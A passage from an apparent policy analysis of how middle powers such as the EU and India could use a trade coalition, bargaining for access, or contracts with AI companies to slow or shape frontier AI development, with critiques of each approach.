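1. Countries sign, but their obligations begin only when members represent at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services.
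3. If an outsider continues with more dangerous research, all members respond together. The penalties rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In an extreme case, members treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.
5. As the coalition grows, staying out becomes more expensive. If one superpower joined, it could help isolate the other, which would then have a strong reason to follow.

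Outsiders that joined would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft. The delay in the first stage protects early members from retaliation while they are too few to have influence.

The European Union has about 18 per cent of world output and India about 18 per cent of the world's population, so together they would meet both conditions of the threshold. But neither condition requires members to control anything that AI developers need, so a coalition could pass the threshold without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Including Taiwan would also be awkward because most governments do not recognise it as a state, although it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

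Twenty per cent is also far below the tipping point in the simplified trade model. With 80 per cent of the world economy still outside, most countries would lose more trade by joining than by staying out if the restrictions covered ordinary goods and outsiders retaliated. The early restrictions would cover only AI products, so they would cost less but also put less pressure on the United States and China.

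The United States could deal with coalition members separately, offering the Netherlands lower tariffs, threatening South Korea's security guarantee and leaving the others alone. The planned joint response is meant to spread the harm from retaliation, but some members would still suffer more than others. If the Dutch gave in, the coalition would lose its control over EUV machines, even if every other member held firm. The drafters have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, which might keep a wavering member in but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

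Support at home could fail even without foreign pressure. Limits on American and Chinese AI services would cut businesses and hospitals in member states off from the best systems. A government would have to defend that loss to voters who might not believe superintelligence is close or dangerous. The drafters accept that the plan needs deep conviction among its members. League members gave up trade with Italy but stopped short of the oil embargo when they feared it would mean war.

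The plan also depends on timing. If American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it would bring lasting dominance, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The drafters propose acting early and keeping self-defence as a last resort. The UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and it would be very hard to argue that a training run is one. Members are also unlikely to attack a nuclear power. The proposal is therefore more credible as a way to raise the cost of a race while the leaders are still undecided than as a way to stop a government determined to win.

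### Using the same influence to get access

Several analysts want middle powers to use their bargaining power to obtain advanced AI rather than to limit it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, describe four scenarios, which depend on how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. In one, "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, as it briefly did in June 2026.

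Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, they favour policies that help in most of them. One is controlling a supply-chain chokepoint, which would be most valuable when AI most threatens a middle power's position. Chatham House, a London think tank, also presents specialising in one part of the supply chain as a way to gain influence. Dylan's evidence does not rule this out. The Dutch might find it easier to bargain for continued access to a model than to make the United States stop building one, because granting access would be a smaller concession.

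Anton Leicht, also at Carnegie, puts more weight on what middle powers can contribute. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht explains that a profitable industry that uses AI gives American or Chinese developers a reason to keep offering it their full services. Europe, Japan and South Korea also have factories and technical skills that could turn an AI system's designs into medicines and machines.

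Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier development through their own laws, and thinks such efforts have become counterproductive. In Leicht's view, international agreements will not bind an American government that considers AI development a strategic necessity, so middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. The steel tariffs and the slow start to the AI Act partly support this view. But a country that followed this advice would still be exposed to a dangerous system built elsewhere, even if it had adapted its industries well.

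Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, also criticises the strategy, arguing that closer integration with American developers would make Europe even more dependent on them. Under some versions, European governments would offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for American data centres in return for access. Data centres are hard to move, which gives the host country some influence, but the June restrictions show that a company may be unable to provide the access it promised.

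Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs their help against China. This could get them better terms, but it would also speed up American AI development. A country cannot easily threaten to withhold chip supplies to slow the United States while promising the same supplies to help it beat China.

### Binding the companies directly

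A middle power can sign a contract with Anthropic, though it cannot make the company ratify a treaty. It could write safety conditions into a government purchase or a data-centre permit, and ask its own courts to enforce them against the company's local assets. This could be quicker than a treaty, and Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's progress.

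The companies have recently proposed limits on AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Most of these measures depend on the US government, but a foreign government could ask for the outside testing and the waiting period in a contract.

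OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A contract tied to perplexity could therefore let a company meet the limit while its models became more dangerous.

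These proposals make direct agreements more realistic, because a company that has publicly accepted a waiting period will find it harder to refuse one in a contract. The European code also shows that American developers will accept commitments to a foreign authority when signing makes business easier. But each company has a strong reason to slow down only if its competitors do too, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products might break competition law unless governments approved it. Washington could also forbid companies from giving foreign evaluators access to their models.

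Chinese developers would need to join as well. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI honoured contracts with the European Union but Moonshot signed none, Moonshot could catch up within a few months and publish a model that no contract covered.
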